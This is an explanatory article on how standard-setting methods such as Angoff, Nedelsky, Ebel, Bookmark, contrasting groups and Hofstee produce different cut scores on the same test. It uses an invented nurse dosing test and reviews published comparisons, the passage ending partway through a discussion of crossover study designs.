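# Different Cut Scores from Different Standard-Setting Methods, and What They Imply for AI Capability Thresholds

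## What a cut score is and how the main methods set one

A cut score is the score on a test at or above which a test taker is placed in the higher category, usually "pass". Experts choose it using one of several formal procedures, called standard-setting methods, and two methods can give different cut scores for the same test. In an invented example, a hospital gives 80 newly hired nurses a ten-question test on working out drug doses. A panel of experts reads the questions, estimates how a barely competent nurse would do on each, and arrives at a cut score of 6. Ward supervisors who know the nurses' work then sort them into competent and not yet competent without seeing their scores. The competent nurses start to outnumber the others at a score of 8, so this method sets the cut score there. The 27 nurses who scored 6 or 7 pass by the first method and fail by the second.

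AI developers also rely on cutoffs that experts set. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator says extra safeguards or restrictions apply.

### The performance standard and the cut score

The hospital presumably wants a nurse who can work out a routine dose unaided and who notices when a dose needs a second check. That description is the performance standard, and the cut score is the number meant to represent it on a particular test. The distinction comes from Kane's *Validating the Performance Standards Associated with Passing Scores* (1994), which treats the performance standard as the concept and the passing score (the licensing boards' term for a cut score) as its operational version. *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek's teaching module for measurement specialists, presents this as one of two definitions that have begun to displace the older view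 of standard setting as a search for a right answer.

Anyone defending a cut score therefore has to support two claims. One is that people who score above it probably meet the performance standard and people who score below it probably don't. The other is that the performance standard is reasonable for the decision at hand. Either claim can be false even if the other is true. For example, the hospital could choose a cut score that accurately reflects a performance standard that is too low for nurses, or it could write a reasonable standard and then choose a cut score that doesn't reflect it.

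In practice, the description and the cut score are often developed together. Kane (2002), writing about American bar examinations, describes policy makers who state the standard in general terms, such as readiness for effective practice, and leave a panel to work out the details. The panel drafts a fuller description, tries it on real candidates' work, finds the ambiguities and revises. It then recommends a cut score to the body with authority to adopt, change or reject it. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) note in *Setting Performance Standards* that many people use "performance standard" to mean the cut score itself rather than the description.

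### Methods in which the panel judges the questions

The methods fall into two families. In a test-centred method, the panel judges the test's questions. In an examinee-centred method, the panel judges real test takers and uses their scores to set the cut score. Both depend on the idea of a borderline candidate, a real or imagined test taker who only just meets the performance standard. Leo Nedelsky, who published an early test-centred method in 1954, called this person the "F-D student", meaning a student on the line between a failing grade (F) and the lowest passing grade (D).

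**Angoff.** William Angoff's 1971 method became the most widely used test-centred method. Each panel member estimates, for every question, the probability that a borderline candidate would answer it correctly. Members who find probabilities awkward can instead picture 100 borderline candidates and estimate how many would get the question right. The sum of a member's probabilities is the average score that member expects borderline candidates to get, and the panel's cut score is the mean or median of these sums.

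Suppose the panel's average estimates for the ten questions on the invented dosing test are 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. (The last is the floor, because each question has four answer options and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.) The estimates add up to 5.80. Scores are whole numbers, and Cizek advises rounding up because a nurse who scores 5 has not reached the computed value, so the cut score is 6.

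Panels usually do this in two or more rounds, with discussion between rounds and often with data on how hard the questions were for real test takers. Cizek prints the ratings of 13 panel members for a ten-question test. The recommended cut score moved only from 72.6 to 73.8 per cent between rounds, while the standard deviation of the members' individual averages fell from 6.90 to 4.65 percentage points. A narrower spread can mean that the members came to understand the task better or, as Cizek warns, that one of them dominated the discussion.

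Angoff's main text proposed a cruder method, a yes or no for each question, and put the probabilities in a footnote. Barbara Plake and James Impara revived the yes/no form in the 1990s because panel members found it easier. There is real doubt that people can estimate the probabilities at all. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because of evidence that panel members could not form and keep a stable picture of a borderline candidate.

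Nedelsky's method works only for multiple-choice questions. A panel member crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong, and the method assumes that the candidate guesses blindly among the rest. The expected score on the question is therefore one divided by the number of options left. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give the example of a grammar question with four options. A panel member decides that a borderline candidate could eliminate two wrong answers but would hesitate between the third and the right one, so the question contributes 1/2 to the cut score. On a 50-question test where every question had three options left, the contributions of 0.33 would sum to 16.5, and the cut score would be 17.

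A question contributes 1 if one option is left and 0.5 if two are left, with no value possible in between. A panel member who thinks that a borderline candidate has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly therefore cannot record that estimate.

**Ebel.** Unlike the other two methods, Robert Ebel's 1972 method takes into account how much each question matters. Panel members sort the questions into a grid with three levels of difficulty (easy, medium, hard) and four of relevance (essential, important, acceptable, questionable). For each of the 12 cells, they then judge what percentage of such questions a borderline candidate would answer correctly. The cut score is the average of these percentages, weighted by the number of questions in each cell.

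Cizek gives an example in which five panel members each classify 100 questions, making 500 classifications. The members rated questions essential and easy 94 times and expected 100 per cent success on them, which gives 94 × 100 = 9,400. They rated questions important and easy 106 times, with 90 per cent success expected (9,540), and important and medium 153 times, with 70 per cent expected (10,710). The total across all cells is 37,630, and dividing by 500 gives a cut score of 75.26 per cent, or 76 questions out of 100 when rounded up. If the panel rates some questions as being of questionable relevance, the problem is that the test includes them, although this is a common complaint about the method.

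**Jaeger.** Richard Jaeger's 1982 method asks what candidates should get right, rather than what they would get right. For each question, panel members say whether every candidate who passes should be able to answer it correctly. A member's cut score is the number of yeses, so a member who says yes to seven of the ten dosing questions sets it at 7. Jaeger also wanted a separate panel from each group with a legitimate stake in the result. If the median is 7 for nurse educators, 8 for ward managers and 6 for practising nurses, Jaeger suggests using the lowest, 6. That rule reflects a value judgement, since it favours passing a weak candidate over failing a good one.

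Daniel Lewis, Howard Mitzel and Donald Green introduced the **Bookmark** method in 1996, and it spread quickly through American school testing. They designed it so that panels would not have to estimate a probability for every question. The organisers print the questions in a booklet, one to a page, from easiest to hardest. Each panel member reads from the front and places a marker at the first question that a borderline candidate would not be likely to answer correctly. "Likely" usually means a probability of at least 0.67.

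The page number is not the cut score. A statistical model first converts the marker into a level of ability. In the simplest such model, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)).

Setting P to 0.67 and solving gives θ = δ + 0.71, so the required ability is 0.71 units above the difficulty of the marked question. The organisers average these abilities over the panel and use the model to calculate the expected total score for a person of that average ability.

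Cizek and colleagues show the result with a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds, using a model that also allows for how sharply each question separates strong readers from weak ones. To set the line for the lowest level, twelve panel members each put a marker on page 2, 5 or 6 of the booklet. The cut score came out at about 15 points, higher than the page numbers, because a pupil with a two-thirds chance on page 6 also has some chance on each of the 44 harder pages, and those chances add up. This sum is much the same as in Angoff's method, except that the probabilities come from the model.

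The figure of 0.67 is a convention that specialists dispute. Some prefer 0.50 with the Rasch model. A marker on the same page would then give θ = δ, an ability 0.71 units lower, though the panel could move its markers to compensate.

### Methods in which the panel judges the test takers

**Contrasting groups.** Here people who know the test takers' work, or who have just looked at samples of it, sort them into qualified and unqualified. They should not know the test scores while they do so. The organisers then compute, at each score, what share of the test takers the panel judged qualified. Zieky and Perie suggest as one logical choice the score at which that share reaches 50 per cent. For the 80 nurses, the supervisors' judgements look like this:

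| Score | Nurses with this score | Judged competent | Share competent | Failure rate if the cut score were here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 14% | 8% |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 20% | 16% |
| 6 | 13 | 4 | 31% | 29% |
| 7 | 14 | 6 | 43% | 45% |
| 8 | 14 | 9 | 64% | 63% |
| 9 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 93% |

The share passes 50 per cent between 7 and 8, so the cut score is 8. The invented shares in this example rise steadily, but real ones tend to go up and down from one score to the next, especially when there are few people at each score. The analyst therefore smooths them before setting the cut score, for instance by averaging each share with its two neighbours.

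The Angoff panel and the supervisors answered different questions. The panel estimated how many of the ten problems a borderline nurse would get right. The supervisors never looked at the problems, and their judgements of the nurses are used to find the lowest score at which a nurse is more likely than not to be competent. That score depends on who took the test. If the hospital had recruited better, so that there were twice as many competent nurses at every score and the same number of others, there would be 12 competent nurses and 8 others at a score of 7, and the cut score would drop from 8 to 7. The Angoff panel would have no reason to change its estimates, because they concern an imagined borderline nurse.

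Because the contrasting-groups method classifies actual people, it lets us count mistakes, which Zieky and Perie say no other method does. With a cut score of 8, seven nurses whom the supervisors judged not yet competent pass, and 13 whom they judged competent fail. The total of 20 errors is lower than at any other cut score on this test. The Angoff panel's cut score of 6 would produce 27 errors, with 24 nurses wrongly passed and three wrongly failed. These counts assume that the supervisors' judgments are correct, which they may not be.

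The count also lets the hospital weigh the two errors differently. If passing an unqualified nurse is twice as bad as failing a qualified one, the cut score belongs where qualified nurses outnumber the others by two to one, so that 67 per cent are qualified. If it is three times as bad, the share is 75 per cent. In general, if it is *k* times as bad, the share is k/(k + 1). Weighting the error by either two or three moves the cut score on the dosing test to 9.

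The cut score also depends on the rule for turning judgements into a number. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy*, describe a study that took the midpoint between the average scores of neighbouring groups. The competent nurses average 7.89 and the others 5.68, so the midpoint is 6.79, which rounds up to 7. This is one point below the cut score that the 50 per cent rule gave from the same judgements. Naming the method as "contrasting groups" is therefore not enough to show how a report reached its cut score.

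**Borderline group.** The panel picks out the real test takers who seem to be right on the line, and the cut score is their median score. If the supervisors name nine such nurses, with scores of 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9, the cut score is 7. Using the median limits the effect of anyone wrongly placed in the group. If the lowest of the nine had scored 1 instead of 5, the mean would have fallen from 7 to 6.6, but the median would have stayed at 7.

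The method is easy to explain, but borderline people are usually few, and Jaeger worried that panel members would use the category for anyone they did not know well. A wide spread of scores in the group is a warning sign. A later variant, which Kane describes for bar examinations, avoids the shortage by using all candidates. Panel members rate each candidate's essays on a scale from 2 to 8, where 5 means "just passing", and a regression of ratings and test scores gives the test score that corresponds to a 5. Kane thinks work from 50 to 100 candidates would probably be enough.

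The choice between examinee-centred and test-centred methods depends mostly on what the panel can judge. Kane favours examinee-centred methods for licensing because experienced practitioners already judge other people's work but have no such practice in guessing how an imaginary candidate will handle a multiple-choice question. Zieky and Perie also recommend the contrasting-groups method where trustworthy judgements of real test takers exist. But a test-centred method can run before anyone has sat the test, and its panel can include people who have never met the candidates, such as employers deciding what a school-leaving test in mathematics should require. Zieky and Perie say organisers should check those results against real scores and be ready to admit that the method has not worked.

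### Hofstee's compromise

Every method so far starts from what a candidate should know or can do. A board that follows one of them may end up with a cut score that fails an unacceptable share of candidates, such as two thirds. Willem Hofstee's 1983 method therefore also considers the failure rate, which is the share of test takers who would fall below the cut score. Each panel member gives four numbers: the lowest cut score they would accept even if everybody failed, the highest they would accept even if everybody passed, and the smallest and largest failure rates they would tolerate. The organisers average each number over the panel.

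For the dosing test, the averages might be cut scores of 5 and 9 and failure rates of 10 and 50 per cent. On a graph of failure rate against cut score, a straight line joins the strictest cut and lowest failure rate (9, 10 per cent) to the most lenient cut and highest failure rate (5, 50 per cent). A curve shows the actual failure rate at each cut score, from the last column of the table. At a cut score of 6, the line allows 40 per cent to fail and 29 per cent would. At 7, it allows 30 per cent and 45 per cent would. The line and curve cross at about 6.4, which rounds up to a cut score of 7, so 36 of the 80 nurses would fail.

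Sometimes they do not cross. If the panel insisted on a cut score of at least 8 and a failure rate of at most 50 per cent, no cut score would meet both demands, because 63 per cent of these nurses fail at 8. The panel would have to give up one of them. Some boards therefore use Hofstee's four numbers mainly to check a cut score from another method.

### Where a second method fits as evidence

Kane sorts the evidence for a cut score into three kinds. Procedural evidence covers who sat on the panel, how they were trained, whether the method suited the test and whether the organisers followed it. Internal evidence is the consistency of the results, such as how closely the panel members agree and whether the questions they thought hard were in fact hard. External evidence comes from other sources, such as another test of the same ability or the cut score from a second method.

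A second method therefore counts as external evidence, though it uses the same test and performance standard as the first, and often the same people. Zieky and Perie hold that there is no "true" cut score for even a perfect panel to find, so the second result cannot show whether the first is correct. Still, a second method is often the external evidence a testing programme can get. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl call external evidence generally the hardest of the three kinds to collect, because a suitable second test must measure the same thing at the same level, with cut scores that reflect the same expectations. In a case they adapted from a real school district, the organisers had no such test to compare with the mathematics assessment, so they ran three methods instead. For the lowest of the test's three cut scores, a shortened form of Hofstee's method gave 30 per cent of the total score,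 a yes/no Angoff gave 34 per cent, and contrasting groups gave 48 per cent.

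## How far apart the methods land on the same test

The school district's highest cut score, 48 per cent, is 1.6 times its lowest, 30 per cent, which is close to the typical ratio in the research. Since the 1970s, researchers have found large gaps on many tests and small ones on a few, and the best-known figures for these gaps are easy to misread.

### The early comparisons

Andrew and Hecht (1976) studied a national certifying examination in the health professions with 180 four-option multiple-choice questions. The same eight panel members met twice and set cut scores by both Nedelsky's method and Ebel's. The researchers balanced the order of the methods and the halves of the test so that memories of the first meeting would not distort the comparison. Nedelsky's method gave a cut score of 46 per cent and Ebel's gave 69 per cent. A candidate with 100 right answers would pass by Nedelsky's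 method and fail by Ebel's.

The effect of a gap of 23 percentage points on pass rates depends on how candidates' scores are distributed. If the average candidate answered half the questions correctly and scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 22.5 questions, about 63 per cent would pass with Nedelsky's cut score and about 7 per cent with Ebel's. Candidates for a professional certificate probably do better. If their average were 70 per cent, the pass rates would be about 97 and 53 per cent, still 44 points apart.

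Ebel's method was also stricter in a study by Skakun and Kling (1980), according to a review of the comparisons written for the US Air Force, *Examining Operational Measures of Performance and Developing Methods for Determining Competency Levels* (Fotouhi, Mosher and McCloy, 1992).

Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros (1981) ran a larger comparison on Kansas's ten school competency tests, which covered reading and mathematics in five grades between 2 and 11. Separate samples of teachers used the Angoff, Ebel, Nedelsky and contrasting-groups methods, so differences between the teachers could explain some of the gap between cut scores, though probably only a small part, since each of the test-centred groups had about 25 people. Linn (2003), in *Performance Standards*, gives the results for the grade 8 reading test, which had 60 questions. The four cut scores were 28, 39, 43 and 48. Just over 2 per cent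 of pupils would have failed with the lowest and about 29 per cent with the highest.

### Jaeger's reviews

Richard Jaeger called for this kind of study before most of the research existed. In *Measurement Consequences of Selected Standard-Setting Models*, a conference paper from April 1976, he wrote that he had first meant to divide the methods into "judgmental" and "empirical" ones, but gave that up because every method ends with somebody deciding what performance is good enough. He then listed the errors that can affect a standard. Panel members differ from one another by chance, and a whole panel may lean towards strictness. The questions may be a poor sample of the subject, and the test takers a poor sample of the people the test is for. He could give almost no figures for the size of these errors. He wrote that the existing research was mostly theoretical and that the field needed experiments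 with real people setting standards on real tasks.

His 1989 chapter in the handbook *Educational Measurement* covers 12 studies with 32 contrasts, each a test for which researchers had obtained cut scores by more than one method. For each contrast he divided the highest cut score by the lowest, and the highest failure rate by the lowest. *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures* (Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos, 1998) reports that the median ratio of cut scores was about 1.5. According to Linn, the ratios of failure rates ranged from 1.00 (equal failure rates) to 29.75, with a median of 2.74. In half of the contrasts, the strictest method would have failed at least 2.74 times as many people as the most lenient one.

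Jaeger concluded that different methods generally produce "markedly different standards" on the same test, whether the same panel or randomly equivalent panels use them. The early studies fit his conclusion. The highest cut score was exactly 1.5 times the lowest in Andrew and Hecht's study and 1.7 times the lowest on the Kansas reading test, where the highest failure rate was about 14 times the lowest.

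### What the ratio hides

Jaeger's ratios are good reason to think that the choice of method matters, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters on a particular test.

Each ratio is the highest result divided by the lowest, whichever methods produced them. As Bontempo and colleagues point out, the Angoff cut score may be the highest in one contrast and the lowest in the next, and one contrast may compare Nedelsky with Angoff while another compares Ebel with contrasting groups. A testing programme therefore cannot use the median ratio to predict the effect of replacing Angoff's method with Ebel's. The ratio also cannot fall below 1, so nearly every study would report a ratio above 1 even if two methods differed only by chance and neither was stricter in the long run.

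The ratio also grows with the number of methods. If the Kansas researchers had tried only two of their four methods on the grade 8 reading test, the ratio would have been between 1.10 and 1.71, with an average of 1.35 across the six possible pairs. With all four methods, it is 1.71. A study with more methods will therefore tend to report more disagreement, even if its methods are no further apart than those in other studies.

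Ratios of failure rates can also mislead, because a small lower rate inflates them. Failure rates of 1 and 3 per cent have a ratio of 3, as do rates of 20 and 60 per cent, but the choice of method decides the result for 2 people in 100 in the first case and 40 in the second. Among the early studies, the Kansas reading test has a ratio of about 14, although the choice of method affects only about 27 per cent of the pupils. For Andrew and Hecht's examination, the first pair of estimated pass rates, 63 and 7 per cent, gives failure rates of 37 and 93 per cent. Their ratio is only 2.5, but the choice of method would affect 56 per cent of the candidates. If the lower rate is zero, the ratio is undefined. A comparison should therefore report both failure rates and the difference between them.

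The ratio of cut scores has a milder version of this problem, because it depends on where the scale starts. Andrew and Hecht's two cut scores have a ratio of 1.5 when measured from zero. Blind guessing earns 25 per cent on four-option questions, and the cut scores are 21 and 44 points above that level, a ratio of 2.1.

### The 1998 meta-analysis

Bontempo and colleagues tried to find out whether particular methods are consistently stricter than others. They searched the literature afresh and found ten usable studies, many of which Jaeger had also covered. The studies contained 92 comparisons between Angoff's method and another method, all on multiple-choice tests. To put the comparisons on a common scale, they calculated for each one

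Δ = (C − C_A) / S_A,

where C is the other method's cut score, C_A is the Angoff cut score and S_A is the standard deviation of the cut scores that the individual Angoff panel members set. If the Angoff panel's average is 60, its standard deviation is 5 and the other method gives 66, then Δ is 1.2. A positive Δ means that the other method is stricter.

They averaged these differences in two ways. A fixed-effect average assumes that all the comparisons estimate one true difference, and that the estimates vary only because each panel is a small sample of possible members. A random-effects average allows the true difference to vary between comparisons.

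| Method set against Angoff | Comparisons | Studies | Fixed-effect average | Random-effects average | Published 95% interval for the random-effects average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline group | 22 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.22 | −0.53 to 2.97 |
| Jaeger | 6 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.57 to 1.84 |
| Ebel | 13 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.88 |
| Contrasting groups | 22 | 3 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −1.50 to 1.44 |
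| Nedelsky | 29 | 8 | −1.33 | −1.23 | −3.61 to 1.15 |
| All methods | 92 | 10 | −0.02 | 0.19 | −2.07 to 2.45 |

In the fixed-effect analysis, the borderline-group and Jaeger methods were significantly stricter than Angoff's, and Nedelsky's was significantly more lenient. The table also shows Ebel's as significantly stricter, though the paper's text does not mention it. But the comparisons varied far more than chance would explain, so the assumption of one true difference is hard to defend. In the random-effects analysis, only Jaeger's method still differed significantly from Angoff's, and all six of its comparisons come from a single study with panels of five. Bontempo and colleagues inferred that the methods do not systematically give different cut scores, and that a testing programme can choose among them largely for convenience.

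Their figures don't support a claim that strong. The overall average is near zero because the stricter and more lenient alternatives to Angoff's method cancel out. The average would be the same if every method landed far from Angoff's, half above it and half below.

The random-effects intervals also seem much too wide. For Nedelsky's method, the table gives a standard deviation of 1.21, which is about how much the true difference varies from one comparison to the next. An average over many comparisons should be more precise. Even if the 29 comparisons are treated as only eight independent results, one per study, the standard error is about 1.21/√8 = 0.43, which puts the average of −1.23 almost three standard errors below zero. The same correction leaves the results for the other methods mostly inconclusive, because their comparisons come from at most three studies.

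Bontempo and colleagues' main conclusion is that cut scores vary at least as much within a method as between methods. They measured variation by a weighted sum of squared differences, and found 347 within the five groups of comparisons and 329 between them. These totals support the conclusion, but they also mean that the choice of method accounts for nearly half of the variation, which is a lot for one factor when the studies also differed in their tests, their panels and the information they gave panel members.

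The paper acknowledges that it covers only ten studies, that many of its 92 comparisons share a panel or a test, and that its statistical power was low, so it could easily have missed real differences. Its failure to find significant differences is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Jaeger's review and the meta-analysis conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the gaps between results can be large and still be hard to predict. Jaeger measured how far apart two results on the same test tend to be, while the meta-analysis examined whether the gap runs in the same direction from test to test.

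Variation within a method can be large. Linn describes a North Carolina study in which Jaeger and three colleagues had separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counsellors set cut scores for the same tests. Depending on the panel, the failure rate ran from 9 to 30 per cent in reading and from 14.4 to 71.1 per cent in mathematics. The highest rate was 3.3 times the lowest in reading and 4.9 times the lowest in mathematics. Both ratios exceed the median of 2.74 that Jaeger later found between methods.

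### When the methods agree

Some comparisons have found much smaller gaps. *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations* (Hughes, Schumacher and Wright, 1984) tried four methods on an examination of 862 questions in six clinical subjects from the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which tests American medical students. Twelve medical educators, two per subject, judged the questions in their own field, and a Rasch model put the results on a common scale.

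Two of the methods were Angoff's and Ebel's. The board's own method combines the same probability estimates as Angoff's with data on how hard the questions were for real candidates. In the fourth, called Essential Content, each panel member marks the questions that cover essential knowledge. The cut score is the score of someone with an even chance of answering the hardest of those questions correctly.

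| Method | Cut score | Failure rate | Candidates failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBME | 52.4% | 3.5% | 169 |
| Ebel | 54.2% | 6.0% | 289 |
| Angoff | 55.4% | 8.3% | 400 |
| Essential Content | 73.2% | 85.8% | 4,113 |

The first three cut scores lie within 3 percentage points of each other. Their standard errors are between 1.8 and 2.5 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. They are also close to 50.5 per cent, the cut score the board actually used. The board based that score on the performance of a reference group, final-year students at American medical schools who were taking the examination for the first time. Some agreement was expected, since the same people supplied the judgements for every method and two of the methods use the same probability estimates.

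Even so, the failure rate rises by a factor of 2.4 between the NBME and Angoff cut scores, and 231 more people fail. That factor is not far below Jaeger's median, although the ratio of the cut scores is only 1.06. Two methods can set similar cut scores and still disagree about a substantial number of people, because many candidates may score between the two cuts.

The fourth method would have failed six candidates in seven. Hughes and colleagues blame the way they applied it, because they kept essential questions that turned out to be hard, which an earlier version of the method had dropped. Without this method, the study would have shown clear agreement, so how much methods agree depends on which ones a researcher includes.

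Craig Mills also reported agreement in 1983. He had one group of people use the Angoff, contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods on school tests in Louisiana, and he found no differences between the cut scores.

### Recent comparisons in health education

Medical educators have continued to compare methods, often on practical rather than written examinations. Their studies tend to be small and have found both agreement and disagreement between the methods.

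*How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* (Dwyer, Wright and colleagues, 2016) compared three methods on a clinical examination in sports medicine for trainee orthopaedic surgeons. At each of six stations, examiners marked candidates against a checklist and gave an overall rating. Eighteen surgeons then used the yes/no form of Angoff's method to set a cut score, which was 57 per cent for senior trainees. The borderline-group method and its regression variant both gave 53 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. No senior trainee failed under any of the three methods.

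The Angoff ratings differed more between groups of surgeons than the cut scores differed between methods. Specialists in sports medicine expected a borderline senior trainee to complete 53 per cent of the checklist, newly qualified surgeons 54 per cent and surgeons from other specialties 65 per cent. The difference between groups was not statistically significant either, with only six people in each group.

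For junior trainees, the Angoff cut score was 36 per cent and the other two methods again gave 53 per cent. One of the 21 juniors would fail under Angoff and six under the other methods. Only part of this difference can come from the choice of method, because the performance standard changed too. The surgeons had pictured a borderline junior trainee when they made these Angoff ratings, while the other methods used the same data and the same cut score for everyone.

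*Standard setting* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006) compares Angoff's method with a norm-referenced one, which places the cut score relative to the scores of the group taking the test. In the study, 78 medical students in Birmingham, England, took a 50-question psychiatry test. All 78 passed by the Angoff cut score, and 66 of them, or 85 per cent, passed by the norm-referenced cut score, which was one standard deviation below the mean. George and colleagues also report that the methods agreed on 78 per cent of the students, but this is inconsistent with these pass rates. If every student passed by the Angoff cut score, the methods must have agreed on the 85 per cent who also passed by the norm-referenced one.

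They cite an earlier study by Verhoeven and colleagues in which the order was reversed. Angoff's method failed 56.5 per cent of the students, and the norm-referenced method failed 10.1 per cent. A rule of one standard deviation below the mean fails about 16 per cent of any group whose scores follow a bell curve, however much the group knows. The gap between the two methods therefore depends mostly on how strict the Angoff panel was for those students.

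*Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* (Rostoker, Guillois and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of setting a cut score for a procedure that delivers a drug to the lungs of premature babies through a thin catheter. Forty learners performed the procedure in simulation, and two assessors scored them on a 50-point scale. Five experts using Angoff's method set the cut score at 70.6 per cent. The contrasting-groups method gave 66 per cent, and the borderline-group method gave 63.4 per cent. Rostoker and colleagues recommend the strictest result, 35 points out of 50, to protect patients and give learners who fail more practice.

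The lowest figure, 31.70 points (63.4 per cent), is probably a mistake. The paper describes it as the average of the 13 performances that the assessors rated borderline, but its table of results lists 31.70 as the average of all 40 performances and 29.42 (58.8 per cent) as the average of the borderline ones. If 29.42 is correct, the methods are about 12 percentage points apart instead of 7. If the 40 scores roughly follow a bell curve, about 35 per cent of the learners would fall below 29.42 points and about 70 per cent below 35.

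The contrasting-groups result also depended on who counted as experienced. The 66 per cent cut score came from comparing six learners who had done the procedure more than five times with the other 34. When the researchers counted as experienced the 17 learners who had inserted more than ten breathing tubes, a related skill, the cut score fell to 62 per cent. That drop is almost as large as the gap between the contrasting-groups and Angoff cut scores.

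### Which methods tend to be strict

In their review for the Air Force, Fotouhi and colleagues ranked the methods by cut score in what had become the usual order. Ebel's method tends to give the highest cut scores and Nedelsky's the lowest. Angoff's and Jaeger's fall in between, with Jaeger's often higher than Angoff's.

The best-supported part of the ranking is that Nedelsky's method gives the lowest cut scores. It was the more lenient method in Andrew and Hecht's study, and its cut scores averaged well below Angoff's across the eight studies in the meta-analysis. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty, in *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, say more cautiously that it has often been somewhat more lenient than other methods. Nedelsky reported in 1954 that most instructors found the raw result mild, and he suggested raising it. His suggested starting point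 would add about six questions to the cut score on a 180-question test, or 3 percentage points, which would close only a small part of the gap that Andrew and Hecht found. If only a Nedelsky cut score is available, most other methods would therefore probably give a higher one.

Ebel's place at the top is less certain. His method has repeatedly been stricter than Nedelsky's, but the evidence that it is stricter than Angoff's comes largely from Kansas, which supplied ten of the meta-analysis's 13 comparisons between the two. The other three come from a study of a college English test with panels of five, in which Ebel's method was more lenient than Angoff's by 0.85 standard deviations. On the NBME examination, Ebel's cut score was about a point below Angoff's. The evidence that Jaeger's method is stricter than Angoff's is also limited, since all six comparisons in the meta-analysis come from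 one study of tests for teachers.

The examinee-centred methods are not consistently stricter or more lenient than Angoff's method. Fotouhi and colleagues report that John Poggio's 1984 review of several years of work in Kansas found that both the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods tended to give lower cut scores than Angoff's. In the meta-analysis, the borderline-group method was on average more than a standard deviation stricter than Angoff's, and the contrasting-groups method was level with it. In the 2025 simulation study, both were more lenient than Angoff's.

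The usual order also predates the Bookmark method. The largest set of Bookmark results comes from Kentucky, where it was the most lenient of three methods on 12 of 18 school tests.

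## Designing a comparison that isolates the method

In the invented hospital, the panel that read the questions set a cut score of 6, and the ward supervisors set one of 8. The two groups used different methods but also consisted of different people, so we can't tell from the scores alone which difference produced the gap. Several published comparisons have the same problem.

Changing the panelists alone can produce a very large gap in failure rates. In the North Carolina study by Jaeger, Cole, Irwin and Pratto (1980), which Linn describes, the strictest panel's failure rate in mathematics was 57 percentage points higher than the most lenient panel's. If those two panels had used different methods, most readers would have attributed the gap to the methods.

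### One panel or separate panels

A researcher can keep the people constant by having one panel use both methods. This also makes the comparison more precise, because a member who is strict by one method is usually strict by the other, and that shared strictness cancels out when the two scores are subtracted. Suppose members' individual cut scores have a standard deviation of 8 points under each method. The standard error of the gap between the methods is then 4 points with two separate panels of eight, but about 2.5 points with a single panel of eight whose members' two cut scores correlate at 0.6.

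When the same panel uses both methods, the second set of judgements is not independent of the first. Panel members remember the questions (carry-over), and someone who has just settled on 60 per cent may steer towards 60 again (anchoring). Both effects would tend to shrink the gap between the methods' cut scores, and they may explain some of the agreement between three methods reported in Mills's 1983 Louisiana study. According to Bontempo and colleagues, 16 people judged six overlapping forms of a mathematics test for second-grade pupils, and 15 people judged six forms of a language test. Olsen and Smith (2008), in *Cross Validating Modified Angoff and Bookmark Standard Setting*, describe the results as more mixed, with the Angoff and contrasting-groups methods agreeing on several forms and the borderline-group method differing from both. They add that the same people made the judgements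 for the two methods that agreed.

Carry-over does not always make the two methods' cut scores agree. Andrew and Hecht also had one panel use both methods, and its cut scores were still 23 percentage points apart.

Using a separate panel for each method avoids carry-over, but the gap between the cut scores then reflects differences between the panelists as well as between the methods. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the panels, but chance differences remain and can be large when panels are small. In a panel of five, one member who sets the cut score 20 points higher than the rest raises the panel's average by 4 points.

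Olsen and Smith used separate panels to set cut scores for a 120-question certification exam for home inspectors. Eight people met in Minneapolis and used Angoff's method. A month later, five others used a simplified Bookmark method by web conference, with a different leader. The final cut scores were 85 and 81, and Olsen and Smith took this as evidence that the methods give similar results.

I put little weight on that agreement because it appeared only in the second round. In the first round, the Angoff panel's average was 62 and the Bookmark panel's was 81. After feedback and discussion, the Angoff average rose by 23 points, while the Bookmark average stayed the same. Olsen and Smith do not explain the rise. The final 4-point gap is also imprecise. Its standard error is about 4.7 points, based on the panels' standard errors of 3.91 and 2.54. The result is compatible with anything from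 the Bookmark method being 5 points stricter to the Angoff method being 13 points stricter, even before allowing for the different leaders and meeting formats.

### Balancing the order

In a crossover design, every panel uses both methods, with some panels starting with one and some with the other. If panelists become stricter the second time by the same amount with either method, averaging over the two orders cancels the effect.

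Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, ran a crossover study with 15 teachers at a medical school in Plymouth, England. They randomly divided the teachers into panels of seven and eight, balanced for discipline and for experience with Angoff's method. Both panels used both methods to set cut scores for two 100-question tests, with three weeks between exercises.

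One method was Angoff's. The other was new and ignored difficulty altogether. Panel members rated each question from 1 to 3 on how many other ideas depend on the knowledge it tests, how often students will need that knowledge in the next stage of the course, and how serious a mistake would be. The cut score is the average total, converted to a percentage. These were the results before any discussion:

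| Panel | Test | Angoff | Importance method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 44.6% | 58.8% | 14.2 |
| A | 2 | 40.2% | 61.8% | 21.6 |
| B | 1 | 38.4% | 46.1% | 7.7 |
| B | 2 | 39.2% | 47.0% | 7.7 |

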